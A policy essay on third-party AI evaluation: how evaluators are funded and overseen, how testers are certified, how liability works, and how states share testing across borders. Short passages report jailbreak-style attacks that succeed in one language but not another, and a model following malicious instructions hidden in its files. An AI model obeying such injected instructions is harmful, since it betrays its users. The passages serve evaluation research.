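A compulsory levy would remove the developer's control over payment. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and they can't take a drug to a more lenient agency. A regulator that depends on fees could still come to treat companies as its customers, but no single company can punish it by withholding next year's contract.

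Kalkar and colleagues would use a levy to pay private evaluators. Companies would pay into a fund, and its administrator would invite qualified IVOs to submit plans for each evaluation. The administrator would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. A company could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a pass or for finding more faults. It would also keep a reserve for repeating disputed tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat.

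The fund administrator would never see the findings, so it couldn't favour IVOs whose conclusions it liked. It would see the results of quality reviews, and could send more work to IVOs that did well in them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. An industry fee would fund it, and companies could choose whether to join. Voluntary membership would make the clearinghouse easier to start, but the developers with the most to hide would have the best reason to stay out. The clearinghouse could work if hospitals and ministries refused to buy from companies that hadn't joined.

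The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so agencies should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. This would limit political pressure on individual tests. But the government would also oversee the clearinghouse, and an administration that wanted a favourable result could try to influence which auditors the clearinghouse accredited.

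Experimental evidence supports assigning auditors, though it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year trial described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), researchers assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid the auditors from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

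The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve by itself. Repeating a measurement is also much easier at a factory, where a second inspector can put the same instrument in the same chimney. Two physicians may disagree in good faith about whether a chatbot should have sent a patient to hospital, so an AI fund would need to spend more on repeat tests and couldn't treat every difference as a sign of leniency.

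### What AI can borrow from financial audit

Companies still hire and pay their own financial auditors, and the main protection is that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors' work. Congress created the board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board reviews parts of selected audits, and companies must pay a fee to fund it. The act also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, since a lucrative consulting contract could make them reluctant to upset the client.

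Kalkar and colleagues would copy both measures. Their oversight body would review some evaluations chosen at random, some with high stakes and some that had drawn credible complaints. It could accept the work, demand corrections or find it seriously deficient. An IVO with serious or repeated deficiencies would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its licence.

California has no equivalent of the random reviews. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct. But a developer that received an undeserved pass is unlikely to complain, and the public may never see the audit report. Complaints would therefore have to come mainly from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. Random reviews would be more reliable than waiting for an employee to come forward.

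An inspector can check a company's accounts against published accounting rules, but AI evaluators usually have to work out with the client what a good result would be. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that this happens in all of her engagements. An inspector could still check whether an evaluator followed their plan, counted correctly and disclosed what they couldn't see, but would find it much harder to say that they had set the pass mark too low.

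AI systems also change faster than financial accounts. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading laboratory releases a model about every two months on average, so a developer might release five or six between yearly audits in Illinois. There are also few large frontier developers, so losing one client might force an AI auditor with three to dismiss staff, while an accountancy firm with thousands can absorb the loss.

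Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a power that would also be useful for urgent problems. It can order a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, and can choose the reviewer itself. An AI regulator with the same power could have sent evaluators into OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face without waiting for an invitation. It would need a clear rule for when a review is justified, because the company would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong.

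### How to test the testers

Certification could require a practical test, which would reveal more than an exam. An examiner could give evaluators the files from an invented triage test containing 20 hidden faults, such as a grader that drops long replies, a label that ignores missing measurements and a percentage based on two patients. Forensic laboratories already use broadly similar proficiency tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some tests in evaluators' ordinary work, so that evaluators don't know when they are being tested.

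Even a test with 20 faults measures an evaluator's skill only roughly. If the pass mark is 18, a strong evaluator who finds 95% of such faults would pass about 92% of the time, while a weaker one who finds 75% would pass about 9%. One failure is therefore a reason to test an evaluator again, and two in a row would be a good reason to suspend her.

The certificate should also name the work it covers. Kalkar and colleagues would require an IVO licensed to evaluate AI tutors to get further approval before running hacking tests. They also want evaluators to renew their certificates periodically, as privacy professionals do every two years under one existing scheme.

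Physicians' and lawyers' licences show that they can treat patients or advise clients, but not that they can grade a chatbot's answers. An examiner could test a physician's grading by including some answers twice, weeks apart, to see whether the physician gives the same rating. Other test cases could come from old medical records in which the patient's true condition later became clear. These cases would give physicians some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable judgement.

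Examiners shouldn't remove a physician just for disagreeing with colleagues. In HealthBench, dropping the most unusual raters barely reduced disagreement, and a lone dissenter may have noticed a danger the others missed. Examiners have better reason to remove a physician who often contradicts herself on cases her colleagues rate consistently, or who repeatedly calls an answer safe when the records show the advice would have killed the patient.

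Removal needs a fair procedure because it can end someone's career. AB 1405 requires the agency to give written notice and a chance to correct or contest the finding. But if accountants follow their own profession's standards, the law counts them as meeting its independence rules, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. This avoids duplication but gives accountancy firms a market advantage, even though their standards include little about how to test a model.

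### Catastrophes or everyday mistakes?

The Illinois law and most federal proposals focus on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only against an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The potential harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

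A bad triage chatbot could kill more people than that without meeting the definition. Suppose patients across a country consult it about a million emergencies a year, it wrongly sends home one patient in 200, and one in 50 of those patients dies as a result. It would cause 100 deaths a year, but they would happen one at a time, in different places and without a weapon.

It makes sense to start with catastrophic risks, because a pandemic can't be undone and few people know how to test for such risks. Hospitals, by contrast, can count patient deaths and stop using a chatbot that is causing harm. But if all the money and expertise go to catastrophic risk, nobody will build the methods that hospitals need. A levy could reserve a fixed share of its revenue for each kind of work, so that the two don't have to compete for the same evaluators every year.

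Both sides have something to gain. A high threshold for government action would exempt most of Anthropic's products. Two of Kalkar's co-authors run a project for testing AI in everyday use. The other two authors work at Humane Intelligence, which sells evaluation and would benefit if more businesses had to buy it.

Everyday uses of AI often already have regulators. Medical regulators know more about triage than a new AI agency would, and they can act against unsafe products and hospitals. Kalkar and colleagues accept that following existing sector rules will sometimes be enough. They also cite a survey for Virginia's legislature in which respondents rated a mixture of IVOs and other oversight at least as highly as IVOs alone. But hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders showed how poorly it worked, so existing oversight can miss a weak product for years. A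 medical regulator also can't easily inspect how a general-purpose model was trained, and regulators for schools, banks and courts would each have to attempt the same inspection.

It would make more sense for sector regulators to decide what a system must do in their field, and to hire IVOs where they lack the skills to test it. A separate body could examine the underlying model once for all of them. Even then, much would depend on what the rules cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

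### Too friendly or too alarmed?

Critics accuse evaluators such as METR of being too close to AI companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. A former Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

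Some of the same evaluators face criticism for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Critics suspect that these evaluators will find danger because they expect to find it.

These charges imply opposite biases. Friendship with a company's staff would tend to make an evaluator lenient, while a belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe would tend to make her harsh. The biases won't reliably cancel out, since an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be lenient with a particular company. METR's reviews don't fit either charge neatly, because METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low while criticising the company's reasons for thinking so.

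AI companies reply that the field has always been small and that former laboratory staff understand the models best. Those are fair reasons to hire former staff as evaluators, but not to let them review the work of their spouses or recent colleagues. Rules on financial ties and recent jobs are fairly easy to write. A rule against shared beliefs would be harder to write and could let a government exclude evaluators whose conclusions it disliked.

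A better safeguard is to limit how much evaluators' beliefs can affect the result. If an evaluator must record her tests and her standard for failure before she sees any answers, she has less room to reach the conclusion she expected. A fund could also assign the most important evaluations to two teams with different backgrounds, such as an AI safety group and a cybersecurity firm. If the teams agreed, accusations of bias against either one would not be very convincing.

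### Should a pass help the company in court?

A developer has little reason to pay for a voluntary audit unless it gets something in return, such as legal protection. The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour if someone sued them over harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). Under the signed law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Connecticut's pilot lets verified companies use the result in their defence.

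California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the organisation that proposed it. Fathom also publishes surveys showing public support for IVOs, a concept most respondents had probably not heard of until the survey described it. The evaluators Fathom quotes in favour of accreditation and insurance would gain customers from both. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and clients do struggle to find competent evaluators. But Fathom, the evaluators and the developers could all be satisfied with a scheme that issued many certificates without much scrutiny.

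Legal protection makes the payment problem worse. If a developer can choose its evaluator and a pass protects it from lawsuits, it has a strong reason to choose a lenient one. The injured patient, who had no part in that choice, would then bear the losses from a mistake. California's compromise avoids most of this danger because a court can ask who chose the evaluator, what the evaluator tested and whether the patient's case fell within the evaluation boundary. Stronger protection would be easier to defend if an independent fund had assigned the evaluator.

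Evaluators also want protection from lawsuits. It isn't clear who would be liable if a verified chatbot killed someone, and a small firm could go bankrupt defending one lawsuit. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have made IVOs immune unless they committed wilful misconduct. That goes too far, because people harmed by an evaluator who carelessly miscounted the emergencies would have no claim against her. Specialist insurance, which Brown suggests, would protect small firms and still let victims recover money. Insurers would also have a reason to charge careless evaluators more or stop covering them, even if no regulator had noticed the problem.

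## How can states share evaluation across borders?

A hospital in Nairobi can't rely on an audit made for California. Many of its patients will write to a triage chatbot in Kiswahili, some will have malaria, and "call an ambulance" may be useless advice if no ambulance will come. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenyan researchers have criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, for its Western clinical assumptions and its neglect of tropical diseases.

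Laws differ too. When Canadian testers checked whether AI models would help people violate copyright, one prompt concerned T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so copying it would not have violated Canadian copyright law. Threats also vary. Kenyan testers wrote fraud tasks around M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, and the Hindi translators had to substitute a different service.

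Some evaluation results should apply across borders better than others. A model's knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus is the same in every country, but its safeguards may depend on the language of the request. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports 127 cases in which an attack on a model's instructions worked in Korean or English but not both, 98 of them in Korean and 29 in English. An attacker anywhere can translate a prompt into Korean, so English-speaking countries have their own reason to want Korean testers.

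Few states can do all this testing alone. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. They looked at five African projects that compared models' abilities, and none documented having access to a model before its release.

### Three joint exercises

The main attempt to share evaluation across borders is a network of government testing bodies. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates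 the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | What members tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages, with a separate cybersecurity strand | Singapore for all languages, with extra runs by Australia and Japan; UK for cybersecurity |
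| Agents, July 2025 | Four unnamed models in the main tests | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking challenges | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, Australia and the EU for hacking; France and Korea for variations |

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the Singapore, UK and US institutes gave the same model the same mathematics test and got scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4%. When the teams shared their code and output logs, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which lowered its measured error rate for the model from 10.1% to 3.8%.

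The reading test produced a larger gap, from 73.3 in the UK to 82.7 in the US, because the US team had spent more time improving its prompts, not because of a mistake. Whether that extra work is appropriate depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability should try hard to bring it out, while a hospital may care more about how the model answers an ordinary question.

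In the language exercise, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, an AI grader marked the answers, and members with native speakers checked them. The grader and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the grader had accepted an answer that gave harmful advice because it opened with a warning. The human labels were also imperfect, as four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another on several answers and one reviewer sometimes gave a different verdict on a second reading.

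*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the exercise on AI agents, disagreement between graders and humans rose to between 15% and 41%, depending on the grader and the language. It was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were too strict. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the rise may not be due to agents alone.

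A good safety score can also result from a model's lack of capability. One model scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English for handling sensitive information safely. The Canadian testers concluded that the model was worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, including malicious ones hidden in its files. They expect it to become less safe in Farsi as it becomes more capable. A state that accepted the score without this explanation could overestimate the safety of the next version.

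The hacking tests had a similar problem. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the model was instructed to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Faults like these make a model look less dangerous than it is, and another government could not spot them from the score.

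None of these results is a good basis for ranking languages or models. Singapore's main agent tests used about 156 tasks per language and ran each once, and the institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods, which they did. For example, after the second exercise Singapore kept the AI grader's verdicts on a separate sheet so that they wouldn't influence the human annotators.

### Deciding what to test and running the test

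Adan and colleagues use four questions to examine who controls evaluations like these. Power is about who makes the decisions and controls the resources. Access is about the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, and for how long. Adequacy is about whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. Independence is about whether the evaluator could choose a target, publish the findings and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

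They divide power into two parts. Design authority means deciding what is tested and how it is scored. Infrastructure authority means controlling the resources the test needs, including computing power, data, funding and access to the models.

The authority to publish an evaluation's findings and the authority to control access to the model often belong to different people. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, designed a test called Uhura in six African languages and ran it through OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Masakhane could publish what it found, but either company could have ended its access.

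Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In five, Africans led the design but depended on others' infrastructure or had none. In three, Africans led the design and had at least partial control of the infrastructure. Only two projects, both in this last group, reached what the paper calls high independence.

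Money doesn't fully explain the pattern. One of those two projects, a South African study of how well models detect sentiment in tweets, had no dedicated funding and used university computers and paid cloud services. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that ran on a single cheap consumer graphics card, but researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did the analysis.

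Adan and colleagues coded the roles of all ten network members in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model run in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, which suggests that who runs the models depends on how the network divides work as well as on national wealth.

### Kenya's ten tasks

Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises. In February 2025 its institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In July it also wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the simulated tools the agents would need. It translated the whole test into Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking results. Its staff co-authored both reports.

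Kenya got some of its own concerns into an international test. But its tasks made up only about 6% of the fraud and leakage test, Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Of the four non-lead members that contributed substantially to the exercise's design, only Kenya didn't run a model. Kiswahili, the language Kenya's staff were best placed to check, was also one of the languages in which the AI graders were least reliable.

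Adan and colleagues suggest conditions that would change this. Each member would lead at least one family of tasks, including its scoring, and would get direct access to the models and computing power under written terms lasting several years. Members could publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. The organisers would also have to check automated graders in each language.

These conditions are sensible, although leading a strand takes staff that a small institute may prefer to use elsewhere. The paper's conclusion that Kenya had no documented independence in the language exercise seems a little harsh, because the prompts are public and anyone can download the two models. Kenya could have repeated the test without asking Singapore if it could find the computing power.

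The study relies on public documents, which limits what it can show. A report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so others may have run models that it doesn't mention. Documents also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or were content to specialise. The twelve projects are not a representative sample, and two of them are the joint exercises in which Kenya took part, so the two halves of the study overlap. The link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They plan interviews, which could settle some of these questions.

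### Sharing methods, results or inspectors

States could cooperate much more closely than they do now. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What states must disclose | What developers must grant | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods, separate tests | Test procedures, settings and lessons from mistakes | Access for each state, unless the model is public | It lacks the staff or computing power to use the methods |
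| Mutual recognition of results | Prompts, logs, grader error rates and the tester's conflicts of interest | Permission to pass on results, and proof that the same version is on sale | It distrusts the foreign tester, or its own conditions differ |
| An international inspectorate | Which developers and computing centres fall under the rules, and its own oversight of them | Entry, records, staff interviews and access to unreleased models | It fears espionage, or wants to keep military work secret |

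The network mostly shares methods. In July 2026 it finished its first guide to good practice, on automated tests of language models. A government can follow such a guide without revealing secrets or accepting anyone else's verdict, and members can withhold hazardous details. But every state still has to do its own testing. A developer might face ten requests for the same unreleased model, and would probably grant the ones from governments that could hurt its business.

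Mutual recognition would save much of that effort. In chemical regulation, OECD countries have accepted one another's safety data since 1981 if the laboratory followed agreed methods and standards. Each government still draws its own conclusion from the data. AI testers could likewise accept one another's measurements without accepting the decisions based on them.

Suppose British physicians review 3,000 of a triage chatbot's answers in English and find no severe errors, which puts the rate of such errors below about 0.1%. Kenya could accept that result after reading the prompts and logs, then have its own clinicians review 300 answers in Kiswahili about illnesses common in Kenya. If they also found no severe errors, the rate for Kenyan patients would be below about 1%. This limit is less strict than Britain's, but it applies to the patients who will use the chatbot in Kenya and requires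 reviewing only a tenth as many answers.

The pilot shows the risk of accepting scores without the logs behind them. Three capable institutes got different results on a school mathematics test until they shared their logs, even though both the model and the test were public. If a test is classified, a foreign government may learn only that the model passed.

A state may also doubt another state's tester. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reports that the American testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports. Another government could reasonably refuse to rely on the centre's results until that changes. Developers could also seek out a country with a lenient tester, as they can seek out a lenient private evaluator, unless participating states repeated a random sample of one another's tests.

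An international inspectorate would be the most far-reaching option. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority for the most powerful AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits. It would give states without AI companies a say over models built elsewhere, and they would have little to lose by joining. The states that host the companies would have to admit foreign inspectors, and if those states didn't join, the authority would have few powerful models to inspect.

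The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but an AI model is a file that can be copied. An inspector who examines one copy can't be sure there isn't another elsewhere that has been trained further. The inspector could still check the developer's records and test the copy the developer provided.

The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses states' fear that inspectors will spy on them. A state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years. States may therefore leave even a strong inspection power unused when invoking it means accusing another government.

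A more modest inspectorate could examine governments' testing bodies instead of AI developers. The UN's aviation agency works roughly like this, auditing how states oversee airlines. AI inspectors could check whether a national institute kept proper logs, validated its graders and was free to publish unfavourable results. This would require much less access to trade secrets and give other states a better reason to recognise the institute's results.

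### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

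The aim about independent experts could lead to any of the three arrangements, because the announcement doesn't specify who would choose the experts, what they could see, or what would happen if a developer turned them away. More detail should follow when the UK AI Security Institute publishes its proposed international standards, which are due before the G20 meets in Miami.

Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help a government that has no testers of its own. By the standard of Adan and colleagues, though, that government would gain little independence if London still chose the tests and ran the models.

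Britain is in an awkward position in the negotiations because it would be asking other states to guarantee checks that it can't yet compel at home. Its institute still tests models only with developers' agreement, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This order makes some sense, since many of the leading developers are based abroad.

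Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives the Compact a reach the testing network lacks. No Chinese body is a member of the network, and the reports on its three exercises list no Chinese institution as a participant. Australia ran the extra Mandarin tests in the second exercise. Kenya and Singapore belong to the network but aren't G20 members in their own right, so two of the countries most involved in the language work could have less influence over the Compact.

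Other governments can test some Chinese models without China's help. The American centre did so in 2025 with DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. But testing a downloaded model reveals nothing about what the company is still developing, and the Chinese government has no reason to accept the result.

Repeating the 2024 pilot would be a realistic first step. A Chinese institute and a network member could run the same public test on the same public model, compare scores, and exchange logs where the scores differed. Neither would have to reveal secrets or admit inspectors, and both would learn whether they can agree on test results before trying to agree on the risks a model poses.
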